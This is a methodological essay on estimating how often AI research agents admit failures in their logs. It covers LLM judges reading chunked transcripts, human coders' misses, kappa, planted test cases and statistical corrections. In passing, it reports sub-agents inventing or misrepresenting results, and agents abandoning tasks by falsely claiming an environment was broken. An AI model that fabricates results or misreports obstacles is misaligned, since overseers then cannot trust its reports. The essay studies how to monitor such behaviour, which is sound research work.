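Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of the chunks that contain no acknowledgment. It then passes any one such chunk correctly with probability 1 − *f*. To leave a clean run unflagged, it must pass all *n* of the run's chunks. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability that the judge flags the run anyway is

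1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 1% and 40 chunks, this comes to 33%, so a judge that is right about 99 of every 100 clean chunks would mark about a third of the clean runs as positive. The table shows the result for other values.

| False-flag rate per chunk | 10 chunks | 40 chunks | 100 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

To keep the false-flag rate below 5% for whole runs of 40 chunks, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one clean chunk in 780. A quick test won't show whether the judge is that accurate, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without an error.

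When a run contains more than one mention of a failure, the researcher is more likely to find at least one of them. The earlier formula for finding an event at least once also applies to whole runs, so with recall *r* per mention and *m* mentions, recall for the run is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*. At *r* = 80%, recall is 80% for a run with one mention and 96% for a run with two.

To combine the two formulas, take 100 runs of 40 chunks each, where 30 runs contain two mentions in separate chunks and the other 70 contain none. A judge with *r* = 80% and *f* = 1% will flag about 29 of the 30 positive runs and about 23 of the 70 clean ones, for a total of 52 runs instead of 30. It will count about 87 mentions (48 real and 39 false) instead of 60. Lowering *f* to 0.1% would bring the run count down to 32, so in this example reducing false flags helps far more than improving recall.

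Errors within a run are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one agent in ten habitually calls its intermediate results "broken", and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the chunks in those runs and none elsewhere. The average *f* is still 1%, but the judge wrongly flags only about 10% of clean runs instead of 33%. The number of false mentions stays the same, and they are concentrated in fewer runs. This distorts comparisons between models, because the model with the habit will seem far more willing to admit failure than the others. Misses can cluster too, because a judge that misses an admission may also miss it when the agent repeats it in similar words. Recall for the run is then lower than the formula gives.

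Because *f* also depends on chunk size, the table alone doesn't show that using fewer chunks is better. If the judge's mistakes come from particular passages, such as strongly worded hedges, smaller chunks each contain fewer such passages, so *f* falls as *n* rises and the false-flag rate for the whole run stays about the same. Smaller chunks cause more false flags if the judge tends to report something whenever a researcher asks, or if it needs context from outside the chunk to see that a passage is harmless.

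### Flags that should not add to the count

Some flags look correct within the chunk and still make the total too high. One common case is a fault that the agent admits and later fixes. The wheat agent might write in message 58:

> "Rainfall is in inches, not millimetres. Every result so far is wrong."

In message 63 the agent converts the units and retrains all its models. If a chunk ends at message 60, it gives the judge an unqualified admission and no evidence that the final result is sound. Runs that go wrong and then recover can therefore receive many flags.

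Researchers sometimes overlap chunks so that statements near a boundary keep their context. If each chunk has 20 messages and repeats the last five of the previous one, messages 16 to 20 appear in both of the first two chunks. The judge will read about a third of all messages twice, and adding up the chunk totals will count the admissions in those messages twice. If the judge cites message numbers, a program can easily merge flags that point to the same message.

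Message numbers do not help when the agent repeats itself. The wheat agent admits in message 140 that its image model never converged, and then writes in a progress summary:

> "Status: data cleaned, weather model done, image model never converged."

Both mentions are real, but they describe the same event. Scout's rule for merging lists removes duplicate entries, but two differently worded descriptions of the same failure would presumably both remain unless someone compared their meaning.

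A remark about another agent's work can also look like an admission. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and six days to answer each one. Each run's main agent could delegate work to sub-agents. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in the logs where a sub-agent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its sub-agents' work, caught all five, and none of the false results reached the final draft.

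Suppose the main agent had found false figures in a sub-agent's work, written "These accuracy figures don't exist in any output file", and kept them out of the paper. A judge that saw only this message might flag it as an admission, but the main agent was criticising the sub-agent. Even a researcher who treats the main agent and its sub-agents as one system should not count the remark, because the system corrected the fault. That reason would not apply if the main agent had kept the figures.

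In one of the same runs, the agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and AI reviewers recommended rejection every time. The agents in this study tended to respond to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, so a chunked judge could easily find ten concessions of one weakness. A software bug also forced 14 restarts in that run, and after each one the software pointed the agent back to its project files. If those files contained an admission, the agent may have put it into the log again each time it reread them.

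Mention counts can also be inflated without chunking. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 code 23 interviews about data curation and compared its counts with those published in the original study. Their tool can process long documents in segments, but here the model read each interview whole. It coded everything twice, so some of its counts are ranges.

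| Topic | Interviews, model | Interviews, original study | Mentions, model | Mentions, original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
| Ethics review boards | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
| Consent procedures | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

The model's interview counts were almost the same as the human coders', but its mention counts were 30% to 70% higher. The true excess may be larger, because the original study covered more interviews. Lu and colleagues do not settle whether the additional mentions are errors. The human coders may have counted a long passage as one mention where the model counted several. Chunking would raise the model's count further, because a chunk boundary in the middle of such a passage splits it in two even if the judge would have counted it once.

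### When the evidence is split between chunks

Cutting up a transcript can also hide an admission. Suppose the wheat agent explains in message 70 that its soil model is worthless because half the samples have the wrong coordinates. In message 131, it examines its drought model and writes:

> "Same as the soil model, then."

This admits a second failure, but a judge that sees only messages 121 to 140 can't tell what the agent means and would probably record nothing.

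A chunk boundary can make a lasting failure look temporary, as well as the reverse. In the AutoResearchEval run where the agent found that its metric "trivially rewards AI-only" processing, it began a second simulation and never completed it. A judge whose chunk ended with the new simulation would see a fault and an apparent fix, and would reasonably treat the agent's remark about the metric as debugging.

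How much length matters depends on what the coder is looking for. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), the transcripts that models coded correctly were shorter on average than those they got wrong. But for one theme, covariance, the correctly coded transcripts were longer when the prompt included instructions on how to reason through the task. The paper suggests that evidence for a relationship may be spread across a longer response. Deciding whether an agent fixed a fault also involves judging a relationship, in this case between two distant messages.

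Dubois and colleagues generally advise using chunks, but they ran into this problem when they built a scanner for refusals. They wanted to distinguish agents that refused a cybersecurity task throughout from agents that refused at first and then made progress. They considered chunking the transcripts or stopping at the first refusal, but either approach could have misclassified an early refusal as a final one, so they had their judge read whole transcripts. On 400 validation samples, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused (F1 combines recall and precision, and 1 is perfect), and it chose the right one of four labels 99% of the time.

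This is an impressive result for whole-transcript coding, but refusals are probably easier to find than acknowledgments. An agent that refuses a task usually makes that plain, and persistent refusal affects the entire transcript. An acknowledgment can be a single sentence about a leaked dataset, which is easier to overlook. Still, the scanner shows that identifying an agent's final position can require the whole log, even if short chunks are better for finding what it wrote along the way.

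In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judges assess customer-service and data-science agents one step at a time. For each step, the judge saw everything that had happened so far, but not what came next or its own verdicts on earlier steps. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the judges' flags with the full transcript and marked each flag as correct, as pointing to the right place for the wrong reason, or as one the judge should not have raised.

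| Judge | Flags | Correct | Right place, wrong reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge agreed with the annotators on about 88% of locations and 65% of explanations, slightly above the pooled figures in the table. In the two GPT-OSS rows, using less reasoning raised the share of unjustified flags from 16% to 41%, though it also saves money, which matters when each transcript requires dozens of calls.

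Missing later steps cannot explain all of these mistakes, because the prompt also encouraged judges to be strict by telling them to report any error at all, including inefficient steps. But at least one published example is a premature complaint about a reasonable intermediate step, much like flagging a fault that the agent is about to fix. These judges were looking for errors, whereas a judge looking for admissions can at least point to the agent's own words. We don't know how many errors the judges missed, because the annotators assessed only what the judges had flagged.

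### Checking each flag in context

A second stage can correct many of these problems. The judge first codes chunks and flags anything that might be an admission, with a quotation and a message number. A reviewer, human or model, then returns to the transcript and counts a flag only if the agent wrote the words, they concern its own work, and it did not later fix the fault. Finally, the reviewer merges flags that refer to the same failure.

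How much context a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. For exploring logs by hand, Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading about five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. That should be enough to identify who is speaking, and what "same as the soil model" refers to if the explanation is nearby. It will often be too little for checking repairs, which may come 50 messages later. To find those, the reviewer needs to search the rest of the log, as an agentic judge can.

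Scout offers a limited version of a second stage, in which a model can combine the answers from all segments. Meridian Labs gives an example prompt that tells this model to remove overlapping findings. Because the model receives only the judge's answers and explanations, it can recognise that two explanations describe the same failed training, but it can't discover a repair that no explanation mentions. When the log records sub-agents as separate parts of a timeline, Scout reports the results for each part without combining them, so a sub-agent's admission and the main agent's repetition of it remain separate entries.

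In the earlier example of 100 runs, the judge produced 87 flags, 48 real and 39 false. If the reviewer keeps 95% of the real flags and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 50 remain. The run count falls from 52 to about 31, close to the true 30. The mention count is now too low, at about 50 instead of 60, because the review removed most of the false flags that had been making up for the judge's misses. The reviewer has to check only 87 passages, compared with the 4,000 chunks the judge read.

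The first stage should therefore flag too much rather than too little, since the reviewer can reject a false flag but never sees an admission that the judge missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for collecting labelled examples of rare behaviour, in which a broad scanner flags candidates and a person then reviews them. They do not report testing it.

*Counsel* comes closer to a test, because its annotators did roughly what a second-stage reviewer would do. With the whole transcript available, they rejected 287 of the 1,131 flags, so reviewing flags in context can remove a substantial number of them. The annotators were fairly consistent on the 15 transcripts that all three labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). But each transcript took 20 to 30 minutes, and the study doesn't establish how often the annotators were right. They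 could also see the judge's critique while they decided, which may have made them more likely to accept it. A researcher could reduce that influence by hiding the judge's explanation and mixing in some passages that the judge had not flagged.

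## How much do human coders miss in long logs?

Nobody seems to have measured how many failure acknowledgments people overlook when they read an agent's log. Research on other kinds of search suggests they could overlook a substantial share, because people miss rare targets far more often than common ones. Human errors affect even studies that leave all the coding to an automated judge, since researchers usually calculate the judge's recall and precision from human labels.

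### How people have read agents' logs

AutoResearchEval probably has the most systematic human coding of research runs. Fei and colleagues first had each expert work alone, without a checklist, examining complete runs, including the logs, code, data files and final reports, and writing down any failures they noticed. The experts grouped these notes into patterns and revised the groups until further reading produced nothing new. Three experts then independently labelled the 50 runs later used to test the judge. After comparing their labels, they added, merged or clarified patterns and labelled the runs again. In the fifth and last round, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

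That figure comes from three experts who had already spent four rounds resolving their differences. A new coder with the same written definitions might agree with them less. If the experts labelled the same 50 runs in every round, some of their agreement may also come from having already discussed them.

The coders probably did not read every word. A log of four million characters is about as long as 700,000 words of prose, which would take more than 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of it is code and tool output that an expert can reasonably skim, but a skimming reader can miss an admission between two pages of tool output.

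Kirgis and colleagues studied far fewer runs, five in total: two pilots, the two main runs, and one that repeated a task with a different model and agent software. Two people led the analysis of the logs, with help from seven others and from AI tools whose output the team checked. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. That is more than 20 hours per run, even if the total covers all five. The annotators in *Counsel* needed only 20 to 30 minutes per transcript, but their transcripts were much shorter.

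Labeling all 800 runs in AutoResearchEval by hand would take one person 16,000 hours at 20 hours per run, or about eight years of full-time work. It would actually take less because most of the runs were shorter, but Fei and colleagues still considered it too expensive.

Coders can also miss failures despite working long hours. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations. Some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which is partly why they sought out collaborators with different views. Outsiders can check only some of the work, because one of the two research papers behind the tasks is still unpublished and the team has withheld the detailed logs for it.

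Coders' expectations could distort a count of acknowledgments in the same way. A coder who believes agents hide bad news may read an awkwardly worded admission as an excuse.

### What a high kappa can hide

Kappa measures how much more often two coders agree than they would by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items that the coders label alike. The chance level, *p*ₑ, is the share they would label alike if each coder kept the same number of positive labels but assigned them to items at random.

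AutoResearchEval's published figures imply that the experts found about 24% of the 45 patterns in a typical run. Two coders who assigned patterns at random at that rate would agree on 0.24² + 0.76², or 64%, of the labels. A kappa of 0.85 therefore means the experts agreed on about 95%. Two experts who each marked around 11 patterns in a run would typically disagree about two or three of the 45, which is close agreement for such difficult material.

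But kappa only compares the coders with each other. If both overlook the same sentence, both record "no acknowledgment", and this counts as agreement. Suppose that 30 of 100 runs contain an acknowledgment, and that two coders each find 20 of the 30 without any false flags. Their kappa depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| | Mostly the same misses | Mostly different misses |
|---|---|---|
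| Runs flagged by both coders | 19 | 13 |
| Runs flagged by only one coder | 2 | 14 |
| Positive runs missed by both | 9 | 3 |
| Agreement | 98% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The two coders with a kappa of 0.94 together find only 21 of the 30 positive runs, while the other pair finds 27, even though the higher kappa makes the first pair look much more reliable. Discussion won't recover the nine runs that both coders in the first pair missed, because coders normally discuss only the cases they labelled differently.

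Coders are likely to miss the same admissions when agents word them indirectly. Two coders who have learned from the same examples to look for "failed" or "invalid" may both pass over a remark that a metric "trivially rewards" one side. Training coders together can therefore raise their kappa without raising their recall.

Majority voting can lose further acknowledgments. Dubois and colleagues list it as one way to settle disagreements on subjective questions, and it works well enough when coders disagree about whether a hedge amounts to an admission, but it handles oversights poorly. If three coders each notice 70% of acknowledgments and their misses are independent, 97% will be noticed by at least one coder, but only 78% by a majority. When one coder has quoted a sentence that the other two overlooked, those two should read it before anyone votes on it.

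### Reading only the start and the end

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so that researchers can cover more of them. They offer this as a way to get familiar with a set of logs and warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

Suppose that every run has 160 messages and a coder has time to read 1,600. The coder can read 10 transcripts in full, or the first 20 and last 20 messages of 40 transcripts. If 30% of runs contain an acknowledgment, and half of those have one near the start or end, even a coder who never overlooks anything will find about three positive runs by reading in full and about six by reading only the ends.

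Partial reading is better for exploration because it produces twice as many examples, which helps a researcher learn how agents word their admissions. But it undercounts the runs that contain an admission, giving 15% when the true figure is 30%. Reading more carefully cannot correct this, because the method skips the middle of each transcript. As with truncated transcripts, most of the missed admissions are likely to be unprompted.

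Some of the guide's other suggestions probably bias a count of admissions upwards. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs with tool errors and runs that came close to their message limit, because these often reveal problems. Admissions of failure are presumably more common in such runs. A researcher who wants a rate has to draw transcripts at random or correct for how they were chosen, and in either case has to have someone read them in full.

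### How often people miss rare targets

Someone who reads every message can still miss an admission. The best measurements of this kind of error come from visual search, in which people look at a series of images and report whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later experiments have found it in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

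The effect also occurs with targets more common than 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too. *Individual differences* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not be the only cause of these misses, because tumours and hidden weapons can be hard to see even when they are common.

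How rare acknowledgments are in the same text depends on whether a coder labels single messages or whole runs. The wheat agent's five mentions are in four of its 160 messages, or 2.5%, which is well within the range where people miss many targets. AutoResearchEval suggests that acknowledgments can be much more common when the coder labels whole runs.

The effect has several possible causes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a response bias in which people get used to answering "absent" and sometimes do so before looking properly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Either could easily happen to a coder who has just read 200 uneventful tool calls.

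The comparison with transcripts has limits. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening from older vigilance experiments, in which people had to notice a signal before it disappeared. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and a coder can likewise reread a message. But coding is harder than spotting a shape, because the coder has to understand what the agent is admitting and may have to compare it with a message much later in the log. Some admissions are easier to find than a randomly placed target, because a coder knows to look in a section headed "Peer Review". The laboratory percentages therefore shouldn't be used to correct a count of acknowledgments, though the effect probably occurs in people who read long logs too.

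Looking for many things at once may make rare ones harder to find. In an experiment described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searched for several kinds of target together and did better on the more common kinds. The AutoResearchEval experts looked for 45 patterns, some of which their judge later found in more than three quarters of runs and others in fewer than 1%. If the experts missed a larger share of the rare patterns, the overall kappa would hardly change, because rare patterns contribute few positive labels. A study of acknowledgments would do better to have its coders look only for acknowledgments.

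A second person does not always help. *Individual differences* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in order to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only change that increased the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms.

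This side effect makes sense if people adjust their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) approach the problem in these terms in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People with a lower criterion report more real targets and more false ones. Coders could try the same remedy by regularly practising on transcripts that contain many known acknowledgments, but they might then start to flag hedges too.

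Two people may do better reading separately than searching together, because neither can influence the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives some indirect support for using two readers. It found that catch trials, which are extra images inserted to check or sharpen a reader's attention, did not improve sensitivity (recall) over double screening.

### When the judge is right and the human labels are wrong

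When researchers treat the human labels as the truth, they record a false positive whenever a judge finds an acknowledgment that the coders missed.

Suppose again that 30 of 100 runs contain an acknowledgment. Human coders find 24 of them and make no false flags. A judge flags 30 runs and is right about 27, of which the coders found 22 and missed 5. Its other three flags are real mistakes.

| | Measured against the human labels | True value |
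|---|---|---|
| Judge's recall | 92% | 90% |
| Judge's precision | 73% | 90% |
| Judge's count ÷ number of positive runs | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The judge's total is correct but appears 25% too high. A researcher who then makes the judge stricter will turn an accurate count into an undercount.

Human misses can also make a judge look better than it is. If the judge flagged the same 24 runs as the coders and no others, its measured recall would be 100% even though its true recall was 80%. This could easily happen if people and models both miss indirect wording.

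The same uncertainty affects the validation of AutoResearchEval's judge. The judge's published precision and recall imply that it gave the 50 runs about 500 labels, of which roughly 74 did not match the experts' labels. The judge could run code and recalculate numbers, so some of those 74 labels may mark real errors that the experts missed. If half of them were correct, the judge's precision would be about 93% instead of 85%. Fei and colleagues spot-checked the judge's output, but they don't report how many of the disputed labels were right.

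The obvious remedy is to have people re-examine every case where the judge and the human labels differ, which may also reveal problems with the definitions. For Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner, a researcher labelled the validation samples directly, since refusals are fairly easy to recognise. When the team reviewed the results, they noticed that some models abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. Anyone who changes a definition should also check the existing human labels against the new one, or the judge's correct answers may be counted as errors.

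Re-examining only the disagreements misses the acknowledgments that both the judge and the coders overlooked. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to review a sample of the cases a scanner did not flag. This can reveal some of the overlooked acknowledgments, but estimating how many remain is a separate problem.

Coders might also miss less, especially in the middle of a long log, if they could see the judge's flags while reading, but they might then accept flags they should reject. Nobody appears to have tested this on agent transcripts by giving the flags to some coders and withholding them from others. Dubois and colleagues recommend that coders see neither the scanner's output nor the results the researcher hopes for. The annotators in *Counsel* could see the judge's critiques and still rejected a quarter of its flags, so they did not simply defer to it.

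A study can separate the two effects by having coders first read the transcript unaided and save their labels. The coders then review the judge's flags and record any changes, quoting the relevant sentence for each acknowledgment they add. The additions show how many acknowledgments the judge found that the coders had missed. Requiring quotations limits the judge's influence, though its flags could still sway coders on borderline passages such as strong hedges.

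## How can the true number of acknowledgments be estimated?

Even careful coders miss some acknowledgments and wrongly flag other passages, so a count should come with an estimate of both kinds of error. A researcher can plant acknowledgments in transcripts and see how many the coder finds, read a sample of what the coder did not flag, compare the results of two independent coders, or correct the count with a formula.

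An invented example shows what these methods have to recover. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, and 40 of them contain an acknowledgment. A judge codes the runs under all three designs, with these made-up error rates:

| Design | Recall | False-flag rate per run | Real finds | False flags | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report only | 30% | 5% | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Whole transcript | 65% | 3% | 26 | 2 | 28 |
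| 30 chunks per run | 90% | 14% | 36 | 8 | 44 |

In the last row, the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of clean chunks, and therefore 14% of clean 30-chunk runs. In practice, the researcher would see only the last column, where 15, 28 and 44 would look like results from three different agents.

### Planting acknowledgments

To measure recall, a researcher needs many transcripts known to contain an acknowledgment. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed cases are enough to measure a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. But if one transcript in ten contains a case, someone has to screen about 1,000 to find that many. Planting acknowledgments in transcripts avoids most of this screening.

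The researcher starts with real transcripts that contain no acknowledgment and inserts one into a copy of each. The insertions should vary in wording, in position (say 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through) and in whether they appear in the commentary, a code comment or the final report. The coder then labels the edited copies and the originals in random order, without knowing which are which. Recall is the share of edited copies in which the coder finds the inserted acknowledgment, and the false-flag rate is the share of originals the coder flags. Because each edited copy has a matching original, the researcher can also calculate paired discrimination, as in the support-desk experiment.

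The rest of the log has to be consistent with the planted sentence. If a researcher has the wheat agent write that its soil samples have the wrong coordinates, and the agent corrects the coordinates 20 messages later, the sentence is only a debugging remark.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is a good template for this design. Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, took real sessions with coding agents and had a language model insert a failure into each, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. A filter then removed sessions that looked implausible, for example because the editing model had added a tool's output without the tool call that should have produced it. This left 2,904 transcripts. The judges knew which type of failure to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

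Apollo planted failures rather than admissions, and its judges rated severity from 1 to 10, so its results don't measure recall for acknowledgments. Its method of planting examples should still work well for them. An admission may be easier to insert than a deletion, because one sentence is often enough, whereas a deletion needs a tool call and a matching output.

The main risk is that planted acknowledgments are easier to find than real ones. Mohl and colleagues had this problem when they created artificial flaws to develop their scanners. They gave some agents access to the correct solution, but the transcripts rarely made this clear. When they told agents to reveal their access, the scanners almost always flagged the runs, though these runs were much less realistic.

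Filtering can also change the mix of planted cases. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a benchmark of errors that language models inserted into scientific papers. The benchmark's filters removed some types of error more often than others. A realism filter for acknowledgments might discard the indirectly worded ones because they look odd.

Suppose a judge finds 95% of plainly worded acknowledgments and 50% of indirect ones. If half of the planted sentences are plain but only a fifth of real acknowledgments are, its recall is about 73% on the planted sentences and 59% on real runs. The researcher can reweight the results to match the real mix, but must estimate that mix from acknowledgments that somebody noticed, which are probably plainer than average. I would therefore trust planting more for comparing depths, designs or judges than for estimating how many real acknowledgments a judge finds.

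### Reading a sample of what the coder did not flag

Researchers may check only the flagged runs because there are few of them. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results*, describes the same practice in medicine, where usually only people who test positive have the diagnosis checked. In the invented example, a researcher who checked the 28 flags from whole-transcript coding would confirm 26 of them. The judge would look about 93% accurate, but the check would not reveal the 14 runs it had missed.

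To estimate those misses, the researcher has to read a random sample of the 72 unflagged runs. If the researcher reads 24 of them in full and finds an acknowledgment in 5, the judge probably missed about 15, because each sampled run represents three unflagged runs. Adding the 26 confirmed flags gives an estimated total of 41, close to the true 40. The margin of error is about 10 runs either way because the estimate of the misses depends on only five cases.

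Mohl and colleagues tested their scanners this way. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and then weighted each checked transcript by the number it represented. For unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 flaws confirmed in the checked transcripts, or 70%. Weighting lowered its estimated recall to 25% (95% confidence interval 13% to 51%), because the misses came from a large group of unflagged transcripts that people had mostly not read.

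Sampling is harder when the unit is a chunk. The 100 runs in the example contain 3,000 chunks, about 2,900 of them unflagged. If a reader checks 300 unflagged chunks at random and finds no acknowledgments, up to about 1% of all unflagged chunks could still contain one, or nearly 30 chunks (3 ÷ 300 is a common approximation for the upper limit when a sample contains no cases). The researcher can make finding missed acknowledgments more likely by sampling more heavily where they are likely to occur, such as in the messages after a failed experiment, as long as the estimate is weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

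This method needs fewer assumptions than planting because it uses real acknowledgments, but human readers make mistakes. If a reader overlooks a fifth of the acknowledgments in the unflagged runs, the estimated number of misses falls from 15 to 12. Readers may also search less carefully if they know the judge found nothing, so mixing in some flagged runs and hiding the judge's labels helps.

### Comparing two independent coders

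The overlap between the acknowledgments two coders find can indicate how many both missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are already marked. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) includes a task in which an AI agent has to use capture–recapture to estimate the number of distinct documents in several overlapping collections.

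Suppose one coder finds 30 acknowledgments, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. The first coder found 18 of the second coder's 24, which suggests a recall of 75%. If 30 is 75% of the total, the total is 40. Chapman's formula is a version of this calculation that works better for small numbers:

estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1,

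where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two coders' totals and *m* is the number they share. Here it gives 31 × 25 ÷ 19 − 1, or about 40, so both coders probably missed about four.

The calculation works only if one coder is no more likely to find an acknowledgment when the other has found it. In practice, both coders tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones. Suppose the true total is 60, but 20 are worded so indirectly that neither coder ever recognises them. The coders could still find 30 and 24 acknowledgments, with 18 in common, and the formula would still give 40. This estimates only the number these coders could have found, because the overlap between their lists contains no information about the other 20.

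A large overlap between two annotators is weak evidence that they missed almost nothing, since both could easily overlook the same subtle defects. In the coffee-ordering study, Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues did not apply capture–recapture, but Chapman's formula would give a total of about 17 defective conversations, barely more than the 16 that the annotators flagged between them.

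Language-model judges can also share blind spots. Apollo Research compared judges' errors, measured as the difference between each judge's severity scores and the reference scores. These errors correlated at up to 0.78 between different Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Running the same judge twice is probably worse, because the second run will tend to repeat the first run's mistakes. A person and a model, or two models from different companies, make a better pair.

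Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, but false flags can make it too high. A false flag on one list rarely appears on the other, so it looks like an acknowledgment that one coder missed. Six false flags added to the first coder's 30 real finds would raise the estimate from 40 to nearly 48. The estimate also rises if the coders quote different sentences about one failure and nobody matches them, or if one coder reads mainly the commentary and the other mainly the files. If the researcher has removed false flags and duplicates, and both coders have read the same material, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

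### Correcting the count with known error rates

When the researcher has measured a judge's recall and false-flag rate, a formula can correct the share of runs it flags. A judge flags some runs that contain an acknowledgment and some that don't, so

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate).

Specificity is one minus the false-flag rate. Solving for the true rate gives

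true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Rogan and Gladen developed it for medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

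In the invented example, report-only coding flags 15% of runs with a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40%. The other two designs also come out at 40%, but the estimates are not equally precise:

| Design | Count | Divisor | Corrected number | Margin if error rates are exact | Margin if error rates come from 100 labelled runs |
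|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report only | 15 | 0.25 | 40 | ±28 | ±38 |
| Whole transcript | 28 | 0.62 | 40 | ±14 | ±17 |
| 30 chunks per run | 44 | 0.76 | 40 | ±13 | ±16 |

Dividing by 0.25 multiplies every chance error by four. If the report-only judge happens to flag 18 runs instead of 15, the corrected number jumps from 40 to 52. Three extra flags in the chunked design would raise it only to 44. The 95% margins are rough and treat the 100 runs as a random sample of the agent's work. The last column uses the variance formula from Lee and colleagues and separate labelled runs, 50 with an acknowledgment and 50 without. The report-only correction is almost useless here, because its margin of ±38 means the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 78%. Chunking has much higher recall than a single reading but is hardly more precise, because its false flags add uncertainty.

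Labelling more runs would narrow the margins in the last column, but not below those in the column beside it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-flag rate, and flags 30% of cases. Even if the judge could code unlimited cases, a 95% interval less than 10 points wide would require about 200 human-labelled examples. The best balance between positive and negative examples depends on the judge, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

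*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar ones (recall) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (specificity). The study then corrected the results on a much larger set. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, drawing new values for recall and specificity each time. It resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. A study of chunked transcripts should resample whole runs, since chunks from the same run are also related.

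*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the judge does better than random guessing, meaning that its recall exceeds its false-flag rate. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. If the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its false-flag rate, the corrected number is negative, and researchers usually replace it with zero.

The correction also fails when a system flags nothing, as the automated check in the coffee-ordering study did. The researcher then needs human labels because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no correction can recover a true rate from a count of zero.

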